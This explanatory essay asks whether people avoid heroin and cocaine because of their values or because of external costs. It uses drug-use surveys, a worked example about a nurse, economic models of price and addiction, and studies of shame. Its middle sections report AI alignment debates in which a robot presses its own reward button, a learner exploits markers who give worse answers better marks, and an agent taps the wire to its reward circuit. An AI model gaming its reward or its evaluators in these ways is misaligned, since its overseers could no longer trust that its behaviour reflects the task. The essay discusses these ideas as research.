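# Why values and external costs are hard to separate as explanations of drug avoidance

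## What has to be explained, and the terms used

Most adults never take heroin, cocaine or methamphetamine, although all three can give intense pleasure and illegal dealers sell them in most countries. One common explanation is that these drugs conflict with what people care about, such as their children, their work or their faith. Another is that price, law, danger and disgrace keep people away, and that more people would use the drugs if those deterrents disappeared. It is hard to say how much of the avoidance each explanation accounts for, because people may have come to dislike these drugs by seeing what happens to users. In that case, the deterrents have produced an attitude that looks like a value.

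### How many people use which drugs

The newest figures for the United States come from the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health. The federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs the survey and released it in July 2026. Using self-reports from more than 60,000 people, SAMHSA (2026) estimates that 2.4% of adults have used heroin at least once, 5.7% methamphetamine, 15.4% cocaine, 50.3% cannabis and 83.7% alcohol. The table adds figures for the youngest adults and, from SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health*, the number of people who had used each substance in the past month.

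| Substance | Ever used, all adults | Ever used, ages 18–25 | Used in the past month, ages 12 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 83.7% | 71.6% | 129.1 million |
| Cannabis | 50.3% | 47.7% | 43.8 million |
| Cocaine | 15.4% | 6.0% | 2.0 million |
| Methamphetamine | 5.7% | 1.3% | 1.8 million |
| Heroin | 2.4% | 0.5% | 412,000 |

So people avoid some drugs more than others, and the law alone does not explain which. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) counts cannabis as an illicit drug (though many US states now permit its sale), yet nearly as many adults have tried it (50.3%) as have smoked a cigarette (54.0%). Chemistry alone does not explain the pattern either. Crack is a smokable form of cocaine, and only 3.8% of adults have ever used it.

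These numbers also include two kinds of restraint, since some people never try a drug and many others try it but do not continue. About 40.8 million Americans aged 12 or over have used cocaine at some time, but only about one in twenty of them had used it in the past month. The share is about one in sixteen for heroin and about one in three for cannabis. People who have given up cocaine know its effects firsthand, so an explanation that fits them may not fit people who have never tried it.

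The survey probably understates use. According to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, it covers civilians who live outside institutions, so it leaves out people in jail. It also misses homeless people who are not in shelters. Heavy heroin use is likely to be more common in both groups than in the households surveyed. Some respondents will also hide their drug use. Neither problem looks large enough to raise the 2.4% figure to anywhere near a majority.

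Australia shows a similar pattern. *Illicit drug use*, by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), reports that 47% of people aged 14 and over in its 2022–23 household survey had used a drug illicitly at some point in their lives. In the previous twelve months, 11.5% had used cannabis and 4.5% had used cocaine. *Has the prevalence of cocaine use in Australia changed over time?*, by NCETA, an addiction research centre at Flinders University, uses the same survey and puts lifetime cocaine use at 14%, up from 4% in 2001. The 14% is almost exactly the American figure for people aged 12 and over.

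Drug use also varies widely by age group. A quarter of Australians in their thirties have used cocaine, compared with 3% of those aged 60 or over, according to NCETA's *Are younger or older Australians more likely to have used cocaine?*. People who have used a drug will always count as having used it, so most of that gap must reflect differences between generations rather than stages of life. So while people generally avoid hard drugs, the amount of restraint that needs explaining depends on the drug, the decade and the generation.

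### One refusal, many reasons

Not using a drug also differs from refusing it. Many people in these surveys have never been offered one, so it helps to look at someone who has.

Maya is a nurse with a young daughter. At a party, a friend offers her a free line of cocaine. She has never tried it, and she says no.

Some of Maya's possible reasons are values. A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and acts on even when no penalty or payment depends on it. Other reasons are external costs, which are penalties for using a drug that come from outside her values, namely price, legal risk, bodily danger and lost standing. Economists use the similar word "externality" for harm that falls on other people, but if Maya cares about harm to others, that is one of her values and not an external cost. Stigma is an external cost because it is the loss of standing that a person suffers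 only if others know about their drug use.

A learned aversion is a dislike or refusal that someone has acquired by experiencing, seeing or being told about costs. It can operate without the person weighing those costs again. If Maya has treated overdoses for ten years, for example, she may recoil at the sight of the powder without estimating her own chance of an overdose.

We can roughly sort her reasons by imagining that she could face no penalty, but that everything else about the drug and its trade stayed the same.

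| Maya's reason | What kind of reason it is | Would it still move her if no penalty could reach her? |
|---|---|---|
| A habit would cost more than she can afford | External cost (price) | No |
| The police might charge her | External cost (legal risk) | No |
| The powder might contain fentanyl, or strain her heart | External cost (bodily danger) | No |
| The hospital might dismiss her | External cost (lost standing, and her income with it) | No |
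| Other guests would talk | External cost (stigma) | No |
| She wants to be fully awake for her daughter in the morning | Value | Yes |
| She wants no part in a trade that gets people killed | Value | Yes |
| Her faith teaches that intoxication is wrong | Value | Yes, unless what moves her is fear of divine punishment |
| She would be ashamed of herself | Unclear | Probably |
| The idea disgusts her | Unclear | Probably |
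| She does not want to become "that kind of person" | Unclear | It depends on what she means |
| She is simply not interested | Neither | Yes |

The price, the police, the fentanyl, the job and the gossip are clearly costs, while her daughter, her objection to the trade and (usually) her faith are values. Lack of interest is a different sort of reason, because someone who doesn't want cocaine has no desire to restrain. It is easy to forget but may be the most common reason, and it doesn't explain why she doesn't want cocaine.

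Shame, disgust and the fear of becoming a certain kind of person are harder to classify as values or external costs. Shame resembles stigma, but Maya could feel it alone in a locked bathroom with no chance of discovery. If asked what she would be ashamed of, she might say that she had let her daughter down, which points to a value. She might equally say that her mother would be appalled. That feeling is about standing, even though her mother will never find out and Maya won't actually lose any.

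Disgust is even harder to classify. It would persist without any penalties, as a value would, but Maya does not care about avoiding cocaine for its own sake, as she cares about her daughter. Nobody imposes the disgust on her from outside either. It may be an aversion she learned on the hospital ward, and it may also have grown into a conviction that cocaine is wrong, a change the psychologist Paul Rozin called moralisation.

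"That kind of person" can mean at least three things. Maya may be thinking of a woman who has stopped caring about her child, in which case she is protecting a value she holds now. She may be thinking of a woman whom others look down on, in which case she wants to avoid stigma. Or she may only picture somebody slumped in a doorway and recoil without being able to say why.

### Reward, value functions and wireheading

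AI researchers have their own reason to ask why people like Maya refuse drugs. They came to the question through reinforcement learning, which trains a system with a reward signal, and stating it requires some of that field's terms.

Reward here means a signal that strengthens the behaviour or thoughts that preceded it, whether or not the learner wants it. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner gives the example of eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain. The brain then identifies which thoughts and decisions led to the taste (credit assignment) and makes them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts may have been about friends, or about how near the pizza shop was, rather than about reward. Training an AI system can work in a similar way. For example, a trainer presses a button when a robot puts rubbish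 in a bin, and the training algorithm adjusts the robot's network so that it does more of the same. Reward is probably also different from pleasure. Turner thinks so, though he does not know how the two are related.

A value function is a learner's stored estimate of how good a situation or plan is, which it has built from past reward. It allows a learner to prefer a step that brings no reward in itself but leads towards some. One textbook method, value iteration, keeps a number $V(s)$ for every situation $s$ and updates it again and again. In the simplest case, where each action has one certain result, the rule is

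$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later reward. Suppose that taking a drug gives a reward of 100, that nothing else gives any reward, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. A situation in which the learner can take the drug at once then has a value of 100. The value is 90 one step away from that situation and about 66 four steps away. Turner imagines a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. After enough updates, the drug's value has spread back to the learner's current situation, and the learner sets off to get it.

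The learner can do this calculation only if it already has an estimate of the drug's reward. Maya has never taken cocaine, so any estimate she has must come from what she has seen and heard. The word "value" can also mislead here, because a value function can rate a bus stop highly when the bus goes home, even though nobody cares about a bus stop for its own sake.

Wireheading means triggering one's own reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal is meant to reinforce. The name refers to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through electrodes in their brains. Turner's robot would be wireheading if it pressed the trainer's button itself and left the rubbish on the floor. Cocaine is one of the nearest human equivalents because it acts on the brain's reward system without the meal, company or achievement that would normally activate it. Turner calls an agent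 a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. If learning by reward always produced such agents, we would expect a capable AI system to try to press the button eventually. But people also seem to learn partly by reward, and most of them avoid cocaine despite knowing roughly what it does. Turner, among others, therefore cites human restraint as evidence that a mind trained by reward need not pursue reward. The strength of that evidence depends on why people refrain.

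### Three positions

The values explanation is that people refuse these drugs because using them would damage things they already care about. On this view, most people would still refuse them if every penalty disappeared.

The cost explanation is that price, legal risk, physical danger and loss of social standing make the drugs not worth taking, whatever else people care about. If this is right, many people who now refuse the drugs would take them if those costs fell far enough.

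The third position is that people acquire an aversion to these drugs by suffering the costs, watching others suffer them or hearing about them. People who already have the aversion can keep it after the penalties end, but people who grow up without those penalties might never acquire it.

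## The explanation from values

If Maya refuses cocaine because she cares about other things, we still have to explain how those things outweigh the drug's appeal. Brains seem to learn partly from reward, but Turner and another AI researcher, Steven Byrnes, have argued in detail that this need not make people want the drug above everything else, even once they know what it does.

### How reward can produce goals that oppose the drug

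In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts people are having when it arrives. Those thoughts are mostly about the world, because people have to attend to the world to act in it.

A person could still become a reward-seeker. If someone in Turner's pizza example orders while thinking how rewarding the meal will be, that thought gets some of the credit, and next time they are slightly more inclined to choose things for the reward. With enough repetition they drift towards wireheading. But even this diner has to think about the shop to get through the door, so the ordinary thoughts gain strength as well. People also come to love their friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. (In 2025 Turner stopped relying on this point about timing for language models, which have read about reward before anyone trains them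 with it, but he thought it still seemed right for people.)

Once people have such goals, they have a reason to avoid anything that would replace those goals. In Turner's example, someone who cares about dogs can see that they would stop looking after dogs if they came to want only reward, and they judge that future by what they care about now. Maya can reason the same way about her daughter. She does not need a separate value against cocaine, because almost any goal gives a person a reason not to lose it.

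This would explain why people who agree about little else refuse the same drugs. It may also partly explain why people avoid some drugs more than others. Nicotine is highly addictive, yet more than half of American adults have smoked a cigarette, possibly because few people expect smoking to make them stop loving their children. But cigarettes are also legal, so external costs explain the difference just as well.

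Turner also has to deal with the learner that crosses the world to get a drug. Mathematicians have proved that certain learning methods eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but these proofs rely on conditions that fail in real life, such as the learner trying everything. A real learner that did this would die long before it finished learning, because it would have to try things like dropping an anvil on its own head, an example from Byrnes. People choose what to try based on the goals they already have. If those goals lead Maya to refuse cocaine every time, her brain never receives the reward that would have taught her to want it.

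In a footnote, Turner recommends keeping cocaine out of the crib until children can "model the consequences of addiction". This marks a limit of the argument, because goals protect people from the drug only if they can foresee losing those goals. A baby has few goals and no idea that the drug could threaten them, so a baby who got the drug would learn to want more of it.

### Why the first use looks like a bad plan

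Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of how the brain works. He thinks people compare plans by how good each one seems while they are thinking about it, and that a plan seems good if it contains ideas that past reward has made attractive. The value function computes how good a plan seems. Taking cocaine changes this function so that the person wants to take it again, but the decision to take it the first time depends on the function as it was beforehand. Byrnes therefore doubts that anyone can get hooked on a drug just by understanding how it works.

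He adds that people can only want things they have some idea of. An unfamiliar sensation might be hugely rewarding, but nobody can plan to get it without having thought of it. Maya has only a second-hand idea of cocaine.

A plan can offer a large reward and still score badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Maya expects 100 units of pleasure from the cocaine and 5 from going home sober. Her value function adds 0.2 points for each unit of pleasure and 50 points for being properly awake for her daughter in the morning. It subtracts 300 points for becoming someone who wants little except cocaine. She estimates that if she takes the line, she has a 40% chance of being properly awake and a 10% chance of becoming that person. To exclude penalties, the example assumes that the drug is free, that it cannot harm her body and that nobody will ever find out.

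| | Take the cocaine | Go home sober |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pleasure | 100 units | 5 units |
| Points for pleasure | 20 | 1 |
| Points for being awake for her daughter | 20 | 50 |
| Points for the risk of becoming someone else | −30 | 0 |
| **Total score** | **10** | **51** |

The cocaine scores higher on expected pleasure, 100 to 5, but lower in total, 10 to 51. Maya correctly predicts how much pleasure the drug would give her, but she cares more about other things.

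Suppose she takes it anyway. Credit assignment attaches the reward to the idea of cocaine itself, which becomes worth 60 points. If nothing else changes, the next offer scores 70 and she accepts. She would still refuse if the gain were less than 41 points.

That threshold matters because Byrnes's account, taken at face value, predicts too much drug use. If one use reliably made people want more, a large share of people who have tried cocaine should be using it now. By SAMHSA's count, only about one in twenty of them had used it in the past month. For most people who have tried it, either the change in the value function was small or something else outweighed it. Their values may have outweighed it, but so may the price or fear of arrest.

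A refusal does not prove that someone cares about more than pleasure, either. Addiction makes many people miserable, so someone who wanted only to maximize lifetime pleasure might also refuse cocaine. Byrnes has discussed imaginary pills that come closer to separating the two motives. He imagines a mathematician who hopes to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, and guesses that this ambition comes from curiosity and a wish for admiration. The mathematician would happily take a pill that led to understanding something else important and being admired for it, but would refuse one that supplied only the good feeling, because that sounds like cocaine, and one that planted a false memory of the proof.

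If Byrnes is right about these answers, people want the things that have brought them reward more than they want the feeling. But he was guessing, and Turner's guess about a similar case suggests the opposite. Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. He concludes that people do care about pleasure for its own sake, though usually only weakly. The two guesses are compatible if people would trade a pizza, but not their life's work, for a pleasant feeling. In that case, how strongly someone's values deter them from taking a drug depends on what they think it would replace.

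### Would a good planner take the larger reward?

In the discussion under his essay, Turner gave a version of the argument with fruit. An agent has learned to seek raspberries, which earned it a reward of 1. It now faces a maze with a blueberry at the end that would earn it 100. If the agent understands how it learns, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future and collect fewer raspberries. So it stays out of the maze and never learns to seek blueberries.

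One commenter called this a bizarre combination of abilities. An agent that can predict how a reward will change it must also be able to predict the reward, and a sensible planner would go for the larger reward unless it had some other reason not to. The commenter was confident that EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with that model to improve its value function, would go for the blueberry, but did not report having tried it.

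In Maya's case, the objection is that her value function should learn from imagined cocaine as well as real cocaine. If imagining the high could add 60 points to the idea of the drug, she would accept the first line. So Byrnes's argument about first use depends on how much imagined rewards train the human brain's value function. They must train it a little, since people look forward to things they have never done. But nobody becomes addicted to cocaine by reading an accurate description of it, which suggests that people are not much like EfficientZero in this respect.

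Turner replied that an agent needs only a crude idea of how its values might drift. People noticed that each indulgence in a vice makes the next more likely long before they knew about reward circuits. He admitted that he could not say when an agent would use this knowledge to avoid a reward and when it would take the reward.

The commenter agreed that people often avoid drugs by something like the process Turner described, but explained it differently. In the commenter's view, pleasure is only one of the things people pursue, and their long-term planning aims more at "empowerment", which roughly means keeping the ability to get what they may want later. Heavy drug use usually reduces that ability. This explanation is still based on what people care about, but Maya's love for her daughter plays a smaller part in it.

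Someone else in the thread asked why the agent would not eat the blueberry to protect its love of raspberries. Byrnes answered that this depends on how the agent learns. If training works like evolution, keeping whole agents that score well and discarding the rest, then a raspberry-lover that wants raspberry-lovers to survive should score as highly as it can. If training instead adjusts a single agent while it acts, eating the blueberry makes that agent want blueberries. A person's brain learns in roughly the second way during life, so Maya could not protect her love for her daughter by enjoying cocaine.

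### Manufactured reward as misleading evidence

So far, the drug's reward has been something that Maya's goals must outweigh. At a symposium in May 2026, de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposed that she also has grounds to discount it. On this view, a reward signal is evidence about how good something is, much as light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. The mind uses the signal to estimate a hidden quantity called basic value, and it is basic value that the mind tries to obtain. (The term does not refer to particular things a person cares about, such as a daughter. It refers to whatever the mind is estimating when it ranks one thing above another.)

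The proposal is meant to avoid problems with two simpler views. If people aim at the reward signal itself, then love and science are only ways of triggering the same signals as food and sex, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that triggers them. If reward instead consists in achieving goals that people have acquired, such as their children's happiness, we need to explain how they acquired those goals, since learning a goal seems to require an earlier target to learn towards. De Font-Reaulx separates the signal, which can be simple and innate, from the target people aim at.

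The formal version treats learning as Bayesian updating. Let $\theta$ be a hypothesis about what has basic value, and let $o$ be the signal that a person receives. After the signal, the probability of each hypothesis is

$$P(\theta \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(o \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 10% chance that some new activity is very good. If a strong signal is nine times as likely when an activity is very good as when it is not, feeling that signal raises her estimate to 50%. But cocaine is equally likely to produce a strong signal whether or not taking it is very good. If Maya knows this, feeling the signal leaves her estimate at 10%. Similarly, someone who knows that a picture is an optical illusion does not believe what it seems to show.

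People who know about an illusion still see it, however, and people who know how cocaine works can still crave it. The proposal's mathematics allows for this. De Font-Reaulx shows that a simple learner, which feeds each signal into its value function without accounting for the signal's source, can learn correctly if the signals are right on average. Such a learner fails when the signal is systematically misleading, as when the target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Cocaine looks like another such case. If the brain contains both a simple learner and a more reflective one, Maya could have an excellent reason to refuse and stop being guided by it after a few uses. The proposal is a philosophical model, and nobody has yet tested it on people's decisions about drugs.

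### Whether learning by reward supplied the values

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied under Turner's essay. He doubted that human restraint is much evidence of what reward does to a learner, because human brains do not seem to learn only from reward. He thought the details of people's fear of death, and of their wish for their children to succeed, did not look like products of reward alone. If Maya loves her daughter partly because evolution built parents that way, then her refusal shows that an innate attachment can keep someone from taking a drug, but not that learning from reward produces goals that resist reward.

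Christiano also argued that reward-seeking should have an advantage wherever the behavior that earns the most reward differs from the behavior that does the task best. Markers sometimes give a worse answer a better mark. A learner that thinks about marks can exploit this, unlike one that thinks about the work, so it should do better over many rounds of training.

Turner answered that he was not claiming people learn only from reward. He also said that complicated behaviour does not require a complicated learning process, citing GPT-3, a language model far more complex than the procedure that trained it. Byrnes questioned what it would mean to learn "purely" from reward, since a program that learns from reward contains many other parts, including one that calculates the reward, and programmers still call it a reinforcement learner. He agreed that the genome specifies some things directly,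 such as the circuit that controls heart rate. Christiano accepted that reward is one of several influences on human goals but did not think this was enough to support Turner's inference.

Christiano seems to be right on that narrow point. Turner's argument requires that reward produced the particular goals that make people refuse, and nobody in the exchange gave evidence that it did. But the objection only slightly weakens the values explanation, because Maya would still be refusing because of her daughter, whether her love came from evolution, learning or both.

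A commenter in a separate discussion with Byrnes took the evolutionary idea further. A dim agent might enjoy watching videos of its reward button, a cleverer one would want somebody to press the real button, and one cleverer still would notice the wire from the button to its reward circuit. Learning from reward alone should therefore make a clever agent want to trigger that circuit directly. The commenter was clever enough to understand cocaine but did not want it, and concluded that something else, perhaps evolution, must have fixed what people care about.

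Byrnes started from the same fact and drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks the brain does learn from reward, but that this does not imply wanting cocaine. The agent would lose interest in the videos because no reward follows them. It would leave the wire alone because, by its current value function, cutting into the wall would destroy the thing it likes best and make it stop caring about that thing. Both sides predict that an intelligent person may refuse cocaine, so a refusal cannot show which is right. Refined cocaine is also too recent for evolution to have prepared people for it. At most, evolution could have given them something more general, such as caring more about real events than about feelings.

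The same commenter suggested that people inherit much of what they care about from culture, largely by imitation. Byrnes agreed that imitation matters a great deal but thought it works through reward, because people copy others when doing so feels right. On either view, the people around Maya may have strongly influenced her goals.

Maya's foresight must depend even more on them. She cannot have learned from her own experience that cocaine might change what she wants, or that its pleasure is a poor guide to its worth. In the worked example, she puts the chance of becoming someone else at 10% and counts that outcome as 300 points worse than staying as she is. With a chance of 1% and a loss of 30 points, going home would still be the better choice, but by only about 11 points instead of 41. The values explanation assumes the 10% and the 300 points, but she may have arrived at both by seeing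 how cocaine has harmed other people.

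## The explanation from costs

In the worked example, Maya turned down cocaine that was free, could not harm her body and would stay a secret. Real cocaine costs money, can kill her and could end her career, and those facts may explain why she refuses it, without reference to her daughter. If so, many people who now refuse cocaine would accept it once it became cheap, safe, legal and respectable.

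Alcohol is a good reason to take the explanation from costs seriously. It is intoxicating and addictive, and most American adults have drunk it. *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime* (MacCoun and Martin, 2008) cites a 2007 rating of drugs by their intrinsic harm to health and behaviour, published by David Nutt and colleagues. Heroin ranked first, cocaine second, alcohol fifth and cannabis eleventh, yet far more people drink than smoke cannabis. If values alone kept people away from intoxicants, it would be odd for so many to make an exception for one of the more harmful ones. Low external costs could help explain the exception, since alcohol is cheap, legal and socially accepted. A defender of the values explanation can answer, as with cigarettes, that one glass of wine threatens very little that people care about.

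### Explaining behaviour without tastes

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker made the case for costs in its most general form. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed to assume that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". Any difference in behaviour must then come from a difference in prices or incomes, and the economist has to keep looking for it. Economists had usually treated tastes as given. If one person drank and another did not, they said that the drinker liked alcohol more and looked no further.

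This requires a broad idea of price. Stigler and Becker treat people as wanting what they produce with goods, time and skill, rather than the goods themselves. A listener produces enjoyment of music from hours of listening and past training, and a heroin user produces euphoria from heroin. Euphoria has no market price, but it has a "shadow price", which is what a person must give up to produce a little more of it. Two people can face different shadow prices even if a dealer charges them the same for heroin.

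For a harmfully addictive drug, each use also makes euphoria harder to produce later. In a simplified version where time is the only other input, the shadow price is

$$\pi = \frac{w}{MP} + A$$

Here $w$ is what an hour of the person's time is worth, $MP$ is the extra euphoria that one more hour would produce, and $A$ is the cost that today's euphoria adds to later years. People who foresee a large $A$ may never use heroin.

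The same theory covers people who use heroin. Suppose one dose gives someone 10 units of euphoria at first but only 5 after a year. Each unit of euphoria now costs more, so they cut back from 10 units to 8, which takes 1.6 doses. They are using more heroin and getting less euphoria, and Stigler and Becker can explain this without supposing that the person's tastes have changed.

Stigler and Becker disagree here with Turner and Byrnes, who think Maya has reason to refuse cocaine because it would change what she wants. Stigler and Becker think her wants would stay the same but become harder to satisfy.

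### The full price of using a drug

We can add the other costs and write the full price of use as a sum:

$$F = M + S + aL + H + D + bR$$

$M$ is the money paid for the drug and $S$ is the time and trouble of finding it. $L$ is the loss from legal punishment and $a$ is the chance of suffering it. $H$ is the expected damage to health and $D$ is the expected cost of later dependence. $R$ is the standing the user would lose if others found out, and $b$ is the chance that they do. Someone uses the drug if it is worth more to them than $F$.

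The cost of dependence can be large even if the user never gets caught. Becker and fellow economist Kevin Murphy later built a model of "rational addiction" in which the full price of a dose includes the money value of the future enjoyment and earnings the user will lose by taking it.

Suppose Maya and a musician called Leo each think about buying a gram of cocaine for a birthday party. They have the same tastes, each would give up as much as $400 for the experience, and each earns about $30 an hour. But most of Leo's colleagues use cocaine and his bandmate sells it, while Maya works in a hospital and knows no dealer. The figures are invented.

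| Part of the full price | Maya | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100 | $100 |
| Search (3 hours for Maya, 20 minutes for Leo) | $90 | $10 |
| Legal punishment (1 in 1,000 chance of losing $20,000) | $20 | $20 |
| Damage to health | $50 | $50 |
| Later dependence | $100 | $100 |
| Lost standing (1% chance of losing $60,000 for Maya, $1,000 for Leo) | $600 | $10 |
| **Full price** | **$960** | **$290** |

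Leo buys the gram and Maya does not. If the hospital stopped penalizing its nurses for what they did at parties, her full price would fall to $360 and she would buy it too. Someone who saw only their choices might instead conclude that Maya has stronger principles.

Suppose instead that the government legalises cocaine and a shop sells it for $10 a gram. Maya saves $90 in money, $90 in search costs and $20 in expected punishment. Her full price falls only to $760, so she still refuses. The cost explanation is therefore hard to test, because when a reform removes some costs and use barely changes, a defender can always point to the costs that remain.

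Maya obviously doesn't do this sum at a party. Stigler and Becker have an answer to that, because gathering information and making decisions are costly too, and a habit is often cheaper than a fresh calculation. They give the example of a shopper who keeps returning to one seller and only occasionally compares prices. If a comparison costs $C$, the item costs $p$, and the price the shopper pays creeps up by a fraction $\delta$ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between comparisons is roughly

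$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

If comparing prices costs $20, the item costs $10 and its price rises 1% with each purchase, the shopper should buy 20 times before comparing again. Maya may have settled her answer about cocaine similarly years ago, and a small or temporary drop in the costs would not make it worth reconsidering. Stigler and Becker expect even a permanent change to affect young people more than old people, who have fewer years left to benefit from learning new habits. Anyone watching Maya refuse cocaine would struggle to tell whether she was acting on such a habit or on a principle.

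### How much of the price comes from the law

Prohibition can affect several parts of the sum at once. MacCoun (1993), in *Drugs and the Law*, reviewed research on prohibition's effects and counted at least seven ways the law influences drug use. *Examining the Behavioral Assumptions of the National Drug Control Strategy* (MacCoun and Caulkins, 1997) lists them as fear of punishment, availability, price, stigma, informal social control, the "symbolic threshold" effect (illegality itself marks a drug as off limits) and the "forbidden fruit" effect (a ban makes the drug more attractive).

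Rational choice models usually include only fear of punishment, availability and price. MacCoun concluded from the research on these three factors that a realistic account must also allow for limited rationality, moral reasoning and informal social control. He also warned that some effects of the law are counterproductive. For example, if banning drugs makes them tempting, legalisation would remove that attraction along with the penalties.

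The effect on price is the easiest to see. MacCoun and Martin give the example of cocaine that costs $1,500 in Colombia, $15,000 at the American border and $110,000 on American streets. At that ratio, Maya's $100 gram would cost about $1.40 in Colombia. A legal seller would also have to cover transport, staff and tax, but much of the markup compensates smugglers and dealers for their risks. Price affects use, and MacCoun and Martin note that even addicts respond to it.

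Fear of punishment is harder to weigh. By the mid-2000s, American prisons held about half a million drug offenders after a very large increase, yet levels of drug use had stayed fairly stable since 1996. This doesn't show that punishment fails to deter people, because street prices plummeted over the same period, and that fall could have offset the effect of a greater risk of punishment. It is also unclear how much the increase in imprisonment raised the risk to someone like Maya. In one analysis that MacCoun and Martin cite, only 2% of imprisoned drug offenders gave no reason to suspect that they had been involved in distribution. Users are more likely to spend time in a local jail, as up to a third of the people arrested did in a study of three Maryland counties.

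MacCoun (2010), in *Estimating the Non-Price Effects of Legalization on Cannabis Consumption*, estimated that the effects of legalisation other than price changes might together raise past-month cannabis use by about 35%, and thought anything from 5% to 50% plausible. If 10% of people used cannabis each month, a 35% increase would raise that to 13.5%. This would be a large change for public health, but most people would still abstain. The estimate is also a poor guide to heroin, because so many people already accept cannabis that legalising it would remove less stigma than legalising heroin would.

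So the law probably accounts for much of the price of drugs and for a smaller, less certain part of why people avoid them. The cost explanation could still be right, since overdose, dependence and disgrace can all outlast prohibition. We need an imaginary drug to remove those costs too. MacCoun and Martin borrow one called Rhapsodol from a 2001 book by MacCoun and Peter Reuter. It gives half an hour of vivid mental imagery and "a profound sense of love for all living creatures", then wears off with no lasting effects. It works only once a day and only while the user keeps still. People who would still call it immoral, or ban it, must object to something other than its consequences.

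MacCoun and Reuter studied the arguments people make about drug policy and found that few object in this way. Most people who call drug use immoral point to the harm it does. This supports the cost explanation, because it suggests many moral objections would weaken if drugs became harmless. But some of that harm falls on other people, and caring about them is a value. People can also approve of Rhapsodol without wanting to take it, just as Maya might have no objection to skydiving but never do it.

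### Shame as a cost

The explanation so far includes only penalties from outside. In *Conscience, Significant Others, and Rational Choice*, the sociologists Grasmick and Bursik (1990) added a penalty that people impose on themselves through their conscience. They argued that people weigh this penalty much as they weigh punishment by the state, considering how certain and how severe it would be.

In 1985, interviewers questioned 360 randomly chosen adults in a city in the American Southwest about cheating on taxes, stealing something worth less than $20 and driving drunk. The study did not cover drug use. For each offence, people rated from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to feel guilty, to lose the respect of those whose opinions they valued, and to get caught. They also rated from 1 to 5 how big a problem each outcome would be for their lives. Grasmick and Bursik multiplied the two ratings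 to score each threat from 1 to 20, and compared these scores with whether people expected to commit the offence in future. They adjusted for age, sex, education and whether the person had committed the offence in the previous five years.

The table shows the statistical model's predicted share of people who would intend to offend at the lowest and highest scores for each threat, with the other two threats held at 10.

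| Offence | Shame score from 1 to 20 | Legal punishment score from 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cheating | 23.9% falls to 1.1% | 16.7% falls to 1.9% |
| Petty theft | 8.4% falls to 0.7% | 13.2% falls to 0.4% |
| Drunk driving | 39.1% falls to 4.1% | 36.8% falls to 4.5% |

Shame and legal punishment both seemed to deter people from all three offences. Embarrassment had no statistically significant effect on any of them. Grasmick and Bursik suspected that this was partly because they had asked whether others would lose respect for the offender, but not whether others would find out. If Maya were certain that nobody would hear about the cocaine, she could expect discovery to be terribly embarrassing and still feel no threat.

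These are correlations between answers given in one interview, so they cannot show that shame caused the restraint. Someone who sees nothing wrong with driving after a few drinks will expect little guilt and will also be more willing to do it. In that case, their view of drunk driving is a confounder because it causes both answers.

Students gave similar answers about imagined scenarios in *Shame and Rational Choice in Offending Decisions* (Tibbetts, 1997). Those who expected to feel ashamed even if nobody found out were less inclined to shoplift or drive drunk. But students who were generally prone to shame were more inclined to do both, so the deterrent seems to be shame about the particular act rather than a general tendency to feel shame.

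Once shame counts as a cost, the theory can fit almost any refusal. Suppose Maya turns down cocaine that is free, legal, harmless and secret. An economist who believes that she and Leo would enjoy it equally can say that her shame must cost her at least $400. If she accepts it, her shame must cost less. The economist can also count her love for her daughter, as the cost of letting her daughter down. Some figure for shame will make either choice look like a response to prices. The editor who handled Stigler and Becker's paper raised a related worry, writing to them that their section on addiction did not seem to generate any refutable hypotheses.

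Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains compared with its rivals. Explanations based on tastes or values can't be proved directly either, since anyone can invent a taste or value to fit a refusal. An economist who assumes fixed tastes at least has to look for something else that changed, and may find it.

An economist can also measure shame before predicting what people will do. Grasmick, Bursik and Kinsey (1991) did something like this with littering in *Shame and Embarrassment as Deterrents to Noncompliance with the Law*. They surveyed one sample of Oklahoma City residents five years before an anti-littering campaign began and another two years after. The share who strongly agreed that they would feel guilty about littering rose from 37% to 67%, while the share who thought they would probably litter fell from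 39% to 31%. Without a comparison city, we can't be sure that the campaign was responsible. But if guilt had stayed flat while littering fell, that would have counted against the theory.

Measuring shame makes the theory testable, but it doesn't make shame an external cost. Grasmick and Bursik's interviewers told people that their guilt would depend on how wrong they personally thought the act was. A person who feels guilty for that reason is reacting to their own values, so the values explanation also predicts a strong effect of shame. Grasmick and Bursik's results for legal punishment are better evidence for external costs, because they held at any given level of shame.

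### Drugs compared with rich food

A commenter on Turner's essay also raised the cost explanation, questioning his claim that people do not cross the world for a very rewarding drug. The commenter pointed out that some people do travel abroad for drugs, while others become addicts or use moderate amounts for years. Many more abstain, but drugs carry serious health risks and risks of addiction and arrest, and people often don't know how large these risks are. A fairly rational person who dislikes risk would avoid drugs whether or not they cared about pleasure for its own sake.

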